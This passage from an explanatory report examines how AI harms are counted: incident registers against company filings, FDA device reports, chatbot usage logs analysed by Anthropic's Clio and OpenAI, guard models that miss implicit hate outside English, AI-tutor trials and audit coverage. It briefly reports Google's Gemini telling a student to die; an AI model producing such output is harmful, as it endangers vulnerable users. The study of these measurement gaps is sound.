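Company filings could in principle fill some of these gaps, because companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined the three registers and removed duplicates and OECD entries without actual harm, leaving 9,001 incidents. They could compare 1,901 of these with the company's filings from before and after the incident.

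Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for 2% of social harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. For example, Google's parent company had already disclosed the relevant type of risk when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but the company's filings contained no matching risk.

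The comparison favors companies because it counts a general warning about the same type of risk as disclosure. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but social harms are still almost entirely absent from disclosures.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harm to others mainly when it could cost them money. People whose privacy a company violates can sue, but damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim. The registers are more informative than the filings about such harms, since all 169 social-harm incidents in the comparison had received press coverage or had at least left enough public evidence for a register to include them. The study can't show how many harms are missing from both sources, because it starts from incidents already in a register.

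### Mandatory reports on medical devices

US rules require manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report certain deaths and serious injuries involving a medical device, so reporting doesn't depend on a journalist's interest. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

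Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Important details were often missing:

| Field | Missing in reports on AI devices | Missing in reports on devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
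| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Without locations, an analyst can't tell whether failures cluster in particular hospitals or regions. The comparison between AI devices and others is less reliable, because two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). The percentages for AI devices may therefore largely reflect how two manufacturers fill in forms. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but their breakdown by product type implies that four devices could account for at most 82%.

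The number of reports about a device doesn't show how dangerous it is. A device may have many reports because it has many users or an unusually conscientious manufacturer, and MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

### Failures that no single patient can reveal

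Suppose a device predicts an 80% chance that a patient has a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. This is not evidence of a malfunction, because one in five patients correctly given that prediction will not have the disease. If the device makes the same prediction for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly overestimating the risk, but any one of the 70 healthy patients' results could have come from a good device. Nobody has an event to report unless someone compares predictions with outcomes across many patients.

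A device that works less well for one group can escape notice in the same way. Each missed diagnosis looks like the occasional error that doctors expect from any test, and the difference shows up only when error rates are compared between groups. Doctors may also stop using a tool they find unhelpful without telling the manufacturer, since being unhelpful isn't ordinarily a reportable problem.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found adverse-event reports for only 36 of 691 AI devices (5.2%). Manufacturers' public summaries of the evidence left out the demographics of study participants for 95.5% of the devices, so it's often impossible to know which patients a device was tested on before its release.

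A device can have a known problem but no incident reports or safety notices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. It found no reports or notices for 826 devices, yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of these, just over half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. Some manufacturers may have found the fault before it affected a patient. The search may also have missed some reports because it matched records by manufacturer and device name. Many recalls also concern ordinary hardware or software faults, not the AI's predictions.

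### What a register entry can establish

A single well-documented entry can show that a kind of harm happens, but explaining how it happened usually takes more than a news story. Richards and colleagues describe a study that identified 24 sources of risk behind a fatal self-driving-car crash. That study drew on detailed official investigations, which most AIID entries lack.

Registers can also provide a lower bound on the number of harms if someone has checked the entries. AIID records allegations without determining whether they are true. In the self-harm study, software estimated the number of harms in each AIID entry. The total for 2025 was 10,014 to 110,025, almost all of it from two general stories. MAUDE's 943 reports on AI devices include two deaths, but in both cases the report indicated no link to the device, so neither death can count toward a lower bound.

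Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a register with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound on the number of harms, because so many go unreported. This is plausible for common harms but less so for rare ones, where a few mistaken entries could make up most of the count.

To turn a count into a rate, an analyst needs to know how many people used or were subject to the system and what fraction of harms entered the register. Analysts can compare counts over time without knowing that fraction only if it stays constant. The OECD replaced its older classification method with language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier cases. Part of the rise from 8 to 77 matching entries in the self-harm study could therefore come from the change in method.

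The ratio rule also applies to rankings of groups. If one country has English-language newspapers and active consumer lawyers and another has neither, a loan refusal in the first could well be ten times as likely to be reported. Ten times as many recorded refusals per applicant in the first country therefore wouldn't show that its lenders do more harm.

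## Usage logs and measured benefits

A company that runs a chatbot can learn what happened in a conversation without a complaint or a news story, because it stores the conversation. Its logs include harms that users never noticed and benefits that nobody would think to report. But staff can't read millions of chats, and many chats contain medical, financial or business secrets. AI companies therefore use AI models to read the chats, and they publish only totals.

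### How a company studies a million conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. It works in five steps:

1. The system draws a random sample of conversations.
2. A model answers set questions about each one, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
3. Software groups conversations with similar answers.
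4. The system deletes any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example.
5. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes groups whose summaries still contain private information.

On nearly 20,000 invented chats with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing, and it did well across languages. In 2026, three outside research groups used the system, now called Anthropic Insights, for their own studies. Anthropic (2026) reports that some of their questions worked on a public set of chats but produced misleading categories on Claude's. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations.

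The wording of a question can also produce false reports of harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however small.

### Whose conversations count

Clio's first published results came from a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans and left out business customers. The newest edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, from June 2026, samples conversations continuously instead of a week at a time (Anthropic 2026). The index also covers the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software, but it includes only the API traffic that reaches Anthropic directly.

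OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, from September 2025, used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations from consumer plans. *What ChatGPT Users Want* adds that the messages came from logged-in users over 18. For a later dataset, OpenAI also left out banned accounts, conversations users had deleted, and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training.

There are good reasons for these exclusions, but each removes some kinds of harm from the sample. A user who deletes a frightening exchange also deletes the evidence of it. Excluding banned accounts leaves out some of the worst misuse. A child who gives a false age may stay in the sample but be counted as an adult. An official at the benefits agency who used a chatbot to draft decisions would probably do so through a business account, which the sample excludes.

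OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that its data understate use at work and in education because they leave out the company's coding, enterprise and education products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, still covers only individual accounts, though the company publishes separate figures on organisations. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of business users, analysed 105,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot but left out educational institutions and data that fall under Microsoft's EU storage rules.

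Results from one company's users may not hold for another's. Among ChatGPT users whose names OpenAI could classify by gender, 52% had typically feminine names in July 2025. In a survey that Anthropic linked to its usage data in 2026, 12% of respondents were women. The two companies measured different things, but the gap is large enough to justify caution about treating either group as representative of AI users.

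Outsiders can't check the companies' figures against the original chats. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo describes an independent alternative, the AI Observatory, which combines seven sets of chats that users agreed to share. It covers 52 models, which no company's report does. But it has only 24,521 conversations from 5,000 people, and people who share their chats may differ from those who don't.

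### What a minimum group size removes

Suppose a company samples a million conversations, and one in every thousand involves a certain harm, whatever the language. A language with 60% of the traffic has 600 harmful conversations, and a language with 0.5% has 5. If the company publishes only groups with at least 25 accounts, its report includes the 600 cases but omits the 5.

The harm could be four times as common in the smaller language and still not appear in the report, because 20 cases also fall short of the minimum. A reader couldn't tell those 20 cases from none.

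The system might instead put all 605 cases in one group, since it sorts by topic. The total would be right, but the comparison between languages would still be missing, because Anthropic also withholds any overlap between groups that falls below the minimum.

Sampling more conversations in the smaller language would solve this. With 40,000 conversations instead of 5,000, the company would expect to find 40 harmful ones and would almost certainly find at least 25, assuming each came from a different account. Companies often have far more conversations than they sample, so this may be easy to do.

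Higher minimums make the problem worse. Anthropic plans to raise its own substantially, after privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, though they couldn't identify any user. If the minimum in the example doubled to 50 accounts, the harm would appear only if it affected at least one in every hundred conversations in the smaller language.

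Anthropic's safety staff turn off the minimums when they use Clio to look for abuse, and they can trace results to individual accounts. They have used it to find networks of accounts whose conversations looked harmless individually. But Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it identifies patterns across many conversations. They also warn that it can't prove a behaviour is absent.

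### Harm classifiers that work better in English

Software has to recognise a harm before anyone can count it. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. Three were guard models, which label messages to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. The test included both "implicit hate" (hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults) and harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. Native speakers wrote or checked the statements.

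| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Implicit hate missed** | | | |
| Qwen3Guard, small version | 15.0% | 49.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, large version | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |
| **Harmless look-alikes flagged** | | | |
| Qwen3Guard, large version | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% |

The larger Qwen3Guard was better than the smaller one in English but missed more hate in Arabic and Hindi. It also flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in any other language, so a company that published only its false alarms would conclude that it treated Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard missed much less hate, partly because it also flagged most of the harmless statements.

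By the ratio rule, if implicit hate were equally common in English and romanised Hindi, the larger Qwen3Guard would record it about a quarter as often in romanised Hindi (22.9% / 91.4%), ignoring false alarms.

With only about 140 hateful statements per language, small differences could be due to chance, but a 68-point difference could not. Individual Hindi annotators averaged 92% accuracy across the hateful and harmless statements, so the statements were readable. However, the guard models were working outside their intended task, which is judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software, and the paper argues for an approach that such software could take but doesn't test it. The results also don't show how accurate the classifiers are that Anthropic and OpenAI use on their own logs.

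English can have an advantage even over other widely written languages. In tests reported in *CultureGuard* (2025), one guard model recognised 70% of harmful prompts in English, 18% in German and 11% in Japanese. The gap was much smaller on a test of chatbot responses, where the model scored 96 out of 100 in English and 79 in Japanese on a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) gives more reason to think this can be fixed. It found that the pattern of activity inside language models that separates harmful from harmless prompts in major languages also separates them in languages with little training data, although the cutoff between the two shifts. The best classifier, after adjustment with examples from the target language, averaged 93% and 90% accuracy on two further safety tests.

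In Arabic and romanised Hindi, all three guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested were close to chance at ranking implicit hate above harmless statements. A new cutoff wouldn't help, because it wouldn't change the ranking. The models may contain useful information that doesn't appear in their usual outputs, or implicit hate may be harder to recognise than a harmful request. A company can find out how its own classifier performs by having native speakers label conversations. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 test cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting a language with a rate 10 points higher.

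False alarms matter more when the harm is rare. A classifier that wrongly flags just 1% of harmless conversations will flag about 50 harmless conversations and at most 5 harmful ones among the 5,000 in the smaller language. If the flags come from different accounts, the flagged group will easily pass the 25-account minimum, even though at least nine in ten of its conversations are harmless.

### People outside the conversation

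Even a perfect classifier can classify only what is in the log. A landlord who asks a chatbot to write an eviction letter may be delighted with the result, but the tenant appears in the request at most as a name, which the privacy steps are meant to remove. Tamkin and colleagues list as a basic limitation that Clio analyses conversations, not what people do afterwards.

This may leave out many affected people. Stanford researchers who took part in Anthropic's pilot found that in over half of Claude conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, which the researchers defined as work that affects others or is hard to undo. The figure relies on Claude's own classifications and doesn't show how often anyone came to harm, but it suggests that people other than the user often have something at stake.

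People who don't use a chatbot can lose out too. A job applicant who writes their own cover letter may be competing with people who used a chatbot to polish theirs. If that applicant is rejected, no log connects the rejection with AI.

Others disappear from the log because the chatbot served them badly and they stopped using it. If half the speakers of the smaller language stopped using it, the number of harmful conversations in that language would fall by about half, even if the chatbot had not improved.

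Surveys can add what the log leaves out about users' experience, but surveys of users don't reach anyone else. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users to take its survey, in which 86% said they worked faster with AI and 68% said they learned more. However, the linked sample of about 9,700 people left out anyone with fewer than five sessions over a few weeks in May and June, which probably excluded people who had tried Claude and found it useless. About 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample doesn't represent the general population.

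### The average gain when few people use a tool

Suppose a school offers an AI tutor to 100 students, and 5 use it as advised. The tutor raises those students' test scores by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 66% of the others, and has no effect on the other 95. The average effect is 0.4 standard deviations for the 5 students who used it as advised, but (5 × 0.4 + 95 × 0) / 100 = 0.02 for all 100 students offered the tutor, which is barely noticeable.

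Both figures are correct. The first describes what happens to a student who uses the tutor. The second, which researchers call the intention-to-treat effect, is the one a school needs when deciding whether to buy the tutor for everyone.

Results for users alone are harder to measure fairly because people choose whether to use a tool. If those five students were unusually keen and would have improved by 0.3 without the tutor, the tutor accounts for only 0.1 of their 0.4 gain, and the average benefit is 0.005.

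A randomised trial avoids this by comparing everyone offered the tutor with everyone not offered it. Researchers can then estimate the effect on users by dividing the average effect by the share who used it (0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4), provided that the offer had no effect on people who didn't use the tutor.

### The Tennessee trial

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports such a trial, which ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. Students in those grades who needed extra help with maths spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and offered hints and questions instead of answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which included other maths software without an AI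 tutor.

Assignment to the programme raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. The implied effect of taking part for the whole second year was 0.14. These gains resemble earlier estimates for Khan Academy practice without AI, so they are weak evidence that the tutor itself helped.

Students rarely used the tutor for help. In the second year, although 96% sent it at least one message, which on its own would suggest success, the median student sent none on two thirds of the days they practised and asked for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low could measure how often students missed chances to ask for help because they matched messages to exercise records. Chat logs alone would have included only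 the occasions when students wrote something.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, calls 0.14 "the number I want to anchor on". This choice has some merit, because some students left the remedial sessions after their maths improved, so the lower figures include students who no longer needed the programme. But a school that adopts the programme should expect some of its students to leave too, which makes 0.06 to 0.08 the better forecast of the average gain. The 0.14 also measures the effect of participating in the whole programme, including ordinary practice, so it isn't an estimate of what students gain by talking to Khanmigo.

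### The case for publishing users-only results

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, studied students who were already talking to a tutor. The trial involved 165 students in five UK secondary schools. When a student's answer revealed a misunderstanding, the platform opened a chat. The researchers randomly assigned each session to a human tutor or to an AI model whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, students in the AI sessions did at least as well as those with human tutors alone.

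This is useful evidence about the quality of supervised AI tutoring, but it doesn't show how many students would start a conversation on their own. Getting students to do that was the main obstacle in Tennessee.

Users-only results help explain why a tool has little effect on average. A tutor that gives 5% of students a gain of 0.4 and the rest nothing has the same average effect as one that gives every student 0.02. The school should try to get more students to use the first tutor, but it should look for a better one in the second case. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is "ready to go" for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, a study of 83 government schools in India by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, argues that learning software often disappoints at scale because schools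 struggle to put it into practice, not because the software is ineffective.

But more use may not bring the same gain per student. Oreopoulos and Low cite evidence that weaker students gain less from each hour of practice, and that the most impressive results for learning platforms often come from a small minority who chose to use them heavily. One researcher calls this the "5 percent problem". If the school persuaded 45 more students to use the tutor and each gained 0.1, the average gain would rise from 0.02 to 0.065. Someone who assumed each would gain 0.4 would forecast an average of 0.2, about three times too high.

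Users-only results can also hide unequal benefits. Suppose 10% of students in richer schools and 1% in poorer schools use the tutor as advised, and every user gains 0.4. The users-only result is the same in both groups, but the average gain among everyone offered the tutor is 0.04 in the richer schools and 0.004 in the poorer ones. Reporting both figures lets readers see that the tutor helps users equally in both groups, but that students in poorer schools get a tenth of the benefit on average because fewer of them use it.

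## Why audits gather where data is easy to get

Companies study the people who use their products because those are the people they have data on. Convenience also affects which AI systems outside researchers audit, which people they compare and which outcomes they count.

The streetlight effect is named after an old joke in which a policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight. The man says he dropped them in the park but is searching here because the light is better. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, found no printed version earlier than one about a $2 bill in the Boston Herald in May 1924. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the joke to social science in 1964, complaining that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much research on human behaviour.

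An essay in The New Republic gives more recent examples. The number of tweets made it look as if Hurricane Sandy had hit Manhattan harder than the New Jersey shore. Research on why some children do worse at school takes place mostly in classrooms because schools produce large datasets, unlike homes, although many studies show that life outside the classroom matters.

Applied to AI, the critique is that analysts choose systems, populations and outcomes by how easily they can get data, and readers then take the findings as a picture of all the harm AI does. Suppose a country uses 100 AI systems. Twenty are public websites that anyone can test, and 80 run inside companies and government agencies. Researchers audit 18 websites and two internal systems, and find serious faults in nine websites and one internal system. Every finding is correct, but a reader who counts the faulty systems will conclude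 that 90% of them are public websites. If half the systems in each group were faulty, websites would account for only 10 of the 50 faulty systems, or 20%.

### What the literature reviews counted

Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, screened over 500 papers and found 62 audits of algorithms in commercial or public use. Thirty examined Google and 25 examined search, while only four concerned criminal justice. The most common method, used in 30 audits, was to collect a system's outputs automatically. Researchers read the code in only four audits. Most commercial code is secret, which explains part of this pattern. Bandy also suggests that legal obstacles to automated collection helped keep researchers away from social media platforms.

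Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, updated the count to the end of 2024 and found 176 audits of online platforms that the public can use directly. Google Search appeared in 67 audits, YouTube in 31, TikTok in five and Instagram in two. The United States featured in 100 and Germany in 24, but no other country featured in more than ten. English was the dominant language, as it is in the incident registers.

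| Language | Speakers worldwide | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 billion | 132 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 1.1 billion | 5 |
| Hindi | 609 million | 0 |
| Spanish | 559 million | 5 |
| French | 310 million | 7 |

Another 17 or so audits used unspecified mixtures of languages, so a few may have included Hindi. The size of the imbalance also depends on the baseline. English accounts for 75% of the audits, but only 49% of online content is in English and about 18% of the world's people speak it. The ideal baseline would be each language's share of the harm, which nobody knows.

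Forty-six of the audits looked at characteristics such as gender (38 audits) or race (17). Urman and colleagues listed every characteristic any audit examined, and disability isn't on the list.

Lack of access can't explain why audits neglect Hindi, because a researcher anywhere can type a Hindi query into Google. The researchers' locations explain only part of the pattern. Researchers at US institutions contributed to 96 of the papers. Researchers at Swiss institutions contributed to 15, yet none of the audits focused on Switzerland. Other kinds of convenience may matter, such as which languages researchers speak or which results are easier to publish. But if "easy" covers language, funding and readers' interests as well as data, the streetlight explanation is hard to test because it fits almost any pattern.

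Neither review can show how much researchers neglect systems that outsiders can't access. Urman and colleagues excluded those systems by design, and Bandy left out audits by journalists, who sometimes obtain records that academics don't have.

### How a good finding can narrow the search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that people can neglect better options because they already know what one option is worth. This can happen even when every option is equally easy to explore, unlike in the joke, where the man searches where it is easiest.

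In their model, several people choose among projects of unknown value over two periods. After the first period, everyone learns the value of each project that anyone chose. Several people can choose the same project, and each receives its full value.

Their illustrative figures also apply to audits. Suppose five research teams can each audit one of five AI systems this year and one next year. Each system has a 20% chance of yielding a finding worth 15, a 10% chance of one worth 6 and a 70% chance of nothing, so the average is 3.6. If the teams know nothing in advance, they each audit a different system in the first year and all audit the one with the most valuable finding in the second. Each team averages 3.6 in the first year and 11.0 in the second, or 14.6 in total.

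Now suppose an earlier report reveals that one system is worth 6. A team that studies it in both years gets 12. A team that tries an unknown system, while the others stay put, averages 3.6 in the first year. In the second it has a 20% chance of getting 15 and otherwise falls back on 6, for an average of 7.8 and a total of 11.4. Every team therefore stays with the known system, gets 12 instead of 14.6, and never finds anything worth 15. In general, a person acting alone prefers the known project when:

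known value − average unknown value > chance of a top project × (top value − known value)

Here the left side is 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, and the right side is 0.2 × (15 − 6) = 1.8.

The report was accurate but left every team worse off, because each team ignored how much its discoveries would help the others. If four teams had audited the four unknown systems, they would have averaged 14.9 each. The fifth could have stayed with the known system in the first year and averaged 17.3, so every team would rather have the others audit the unknown ones.

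Data helps if it reveals the best project, since everyone can then choose it straight away. Revealing a worthless project does little harm, because people avoid it and explore the rest. The problem also disappears if top projects are common enough that people look for them unprompted, or so rare that searching isn't worthwhile even for the group.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 180 participants, who played 720 rounds in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% probability), a ruby (20%) or a more valuable diamond (20%). In some rounds the researchers revealed one gem at the start. Revealing a ruby reduced the group's earnings by about 5% compared with revealing nothing. It also cut the share of hidden mountains that players explored by 38.6 percentage points, and made groups 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was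 one. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect, and revealing a diamond raised earnings substantially.

Competition weakened the effect. When no more than three players could profit from the same mountain, revealing a ruby still reduced exploration by about 20 points but no longer reduced earnings. When only one player could profit, revealing a ruby had no significant effect.

The researchers found a similar pattern in studies of the genetic causes of disease. Diseases for which scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than diseases with only weak early leads. The first group might simply have been harder to solve, but the result held when the researchers accounted for this. They relied on the fact that genes humans share with mice are cheaper to study and so tend to get attention earlier, whatever their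 importance.

Nobody has run this test on AI audits. The mechanism is plausible where researchers can expect a known fault in a familiar platform to yield another publishable paper. Academics also compete to be first, which should encourage exploration, but Hoelzemann and colleagues cite evidence that follow-up papers receive about 79% as many citations as the papers that beat them. This penalty is probably too small to remove the effect. A funder could counter it by paying teams to audit systems that nobody has examined.

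### What data loses when it travels

An auditor who picks the right system still has to choose an outcome to count. In *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that large datasets systematically leave some things out, because strangers in different places must be able to collect and combine the entries. Nguyen gives each student essay written comments and a grade. The comments can respond to what that student was trying to do, but only the grade can go into an average that a distant employer understands.

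Categories remove more detail. The International Classification of Diseases has separate codes for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair and a commode. For falls in the natural world, the only separate code is for falls from a cliff, so the classification describes urban accidents better than rural ones.

A convenient measure can even move in the wrong direction. An influential US government report judged countries' efforts against sex trafficking by their conviction rates. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be doing worse. The benefits agency's count of overturned decisions has a similar weakness, since it would fall if the agency made appeals harder.

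Nguyen doesn't propose abandoning data, and accepts that personal accounts and local experts have their own biases. The argument is strong against treating existing records as complete, but weaker as a limit on what anyone could measure. The agency's file doesn't show whether a claimant went without meals because nobody asked, but a survey could find out. It would be much harder to put a number on what a family loses when it has to move away from relatives and friends.

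### Health-care cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known example of a convenient but misleading target comes from a 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer and colleagues, summarised in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026). US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs, which were easy to measure, instead of their medical need. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

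An ordinary accuracy test can miss this fault. Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, but the health system spends $10,000 a year on each white patient and $6,000 on each Black patient. A model that predicts these costs perfectly will put every white patient above an $8,000 cutoff for extra care and every Black patient below it. An auditor who compares predicted costs with actual costs will find no errors in either group.

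The researchers compared the scores with better data on patients' health and found the problem that the convenient data had hidden. But health records have gaps too, so a measure based on diagnoses could still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to report who chose a system's objective, what alternatives they considered and why the stand-in represents the real goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree with critics who may object that auditors shouldn't decide public policy, but they reply that choosing an objective is already a policy decision, and that documenting it lets others challenge it.

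### From a model's scores to people's lives

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that a model's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. In hiring, for example, auditors often check whether a tool favours one race or sex, as New York City requires, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent test of whether its tool can identify good workers. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. A tool that scores people on such things could treat men and women equally and still reject applicants for no good reason.

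Another example is Kentucky, where introducing a risk-assessment tool for bail benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within the same county, release rates rose similarly for Black and white defendants.

Suppose the rural counties have 900 white and 100 Black defendants, the urban counties have 500 of each, and the release rate rises by 20 percentage points in the rural counties and 5 in the urban ones. The average increase is then 14.6 points for white defendants and 7.5 for Black defendants. An auditor who examined only the tool's scores could not discover this difference.

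The more directly a model's output determines what happens, the more auditors can learn from its error rate. If the benefits agency stops a payment whenever the score passes a threshold, the tool's error rate is also the rate of wrongful stops. If officials often overrule the tool, the two rates can differ widely. In both cases, auditors can't tell from the error rate who was later evicted, so Narayanan is right that they need to study the whole institution. But "category error" is too strong for systems that act on their scores automatically.

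### What a partial audit can establish

Popular systems deserve attention because small faults in them affect many people. A fault affecting 1% of a search engine's 100 million users reaches a million people, while one affecting 20% of the benefits tool's 10,000 claimants reaches 2,000. Bandy considers the focus on Google warranted for this reason. But losing an income is usually worse than getting a poor search result, and popularity doesn't explain why Instagram appeared in only two of 176 audits.

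Audits of accessible systems have also led to repairs. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru's Gender Shades audit tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. One program misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) reports that Microsoft and IBM accepted the results and promised improvements, and that a second audit two years later found no significant differences in accuracy for the systems tested in the first. Narayanan also credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with some real changes, such as a UK police force altering a risk tool after concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods.

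The second face audit urged auditors to publish the limits of their scope. Geiger and colleagues describe a case in which the company being audited set those limits. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired a firm to audit its product but didn't let the firm examine the most controversial features, including facial analysis. The firm found no bias. That finding may be sound for the features it examined, but it can't show that the whole product is fair.

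The streetlight critique is therefore a valid objection to adding up published audits to find out where AI does most harm, but not to an individual audit that states its scope. Even if every audit stated its scope, 18 of the 20 audits in the example of 100 systems would still concern websites. If researchers instead picked 20 systems at random, they would expect about 4 websites and 16 internal systems, and could estimate how common faults are across all 100. They would need a list of every system in use and the legal power to inspect any system they picked.

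## Estimating the harm that records miss

An auditor who picks AI systems at random still has incomplete records on each one. Statisticians have several methods for estimating how many harmed people such records leave out. Each method combines the records with other information, such as a second list or the known size of a group, and relies on an assumption about people the monitor has never heard from.

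The benefits example is a useful test because we know the right answer. The tool wrongly stopped payments to 7.0% of all claimants: 400 of the 8,000 city claimants (5%) and 300 of the 2,000 rural claimants (15%).

### Weighting

Weighting requires survey answers and the size of each group. In the agency's survey, 200 of the 4,000 city claimants who responded reported a wrongful stop, as did 30 of the 200 rural claimants. The analyst divides each group's size by its number of respondents, so each city answer counts for 2 people and each rural answer for 10. The estimated number of wrongful stops is 200 × 2 + 30 × 10 = 700, or 7.0% of claimants. Without weights, the estimate would be 5.5%.

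The correction works here because harmed and unharmed people in the same group were equally likely to respond. Suppose instead that 10% of unharmed rural claimants respond but only 5% of harmed ones do. The agency then has 185 rural respondents, 15 of them harmed. It would estimate the rural rate at 8.1% instead of 15%, and the weighted total at 5.6% instead of 7.0%. The weighted sample has the right proportion of rural claimants, so checking its make-up would not reveal the error.

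Better weights sometimes solve this. If harmed claimants failed to respond because they had lost their phones, and the agency knows whose numbers no longer work, it can also weight by whether a claimant's number works. It still needs some answers from people without a working phone, perhaps by post.

### Following up people who didn't respond

The agency could instead go back to some of the people who ignored the survey. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) credits this method to Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, who introduced it in 1946. A survey organisation first tries to reach everyone by a cheap method, then makes an intensive effort to reach a random sample of those who didn't respond.

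In the second version of the survey, 1,815 rural claimants didn't respond, and 285 of them (15.7%) had suffered a wrongful stop. Suppose interviewers visit a random 200 of the 1,815 and get an answer from all of them. On average, about 31 will report a wrongful stop, so the analyst applies that 15.7% to all 1,815 and adds the 15 harmed people who responded at the start:

(15 + 0.157 × 1,815) / 2,000 = 15%

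The standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the margin of error is roughly ±4.6 points. That is imprecise, but enough to show that the rural rate is well above the city's 5%. The estimate from the 185 people who volunteered their answers was 7 points too low.

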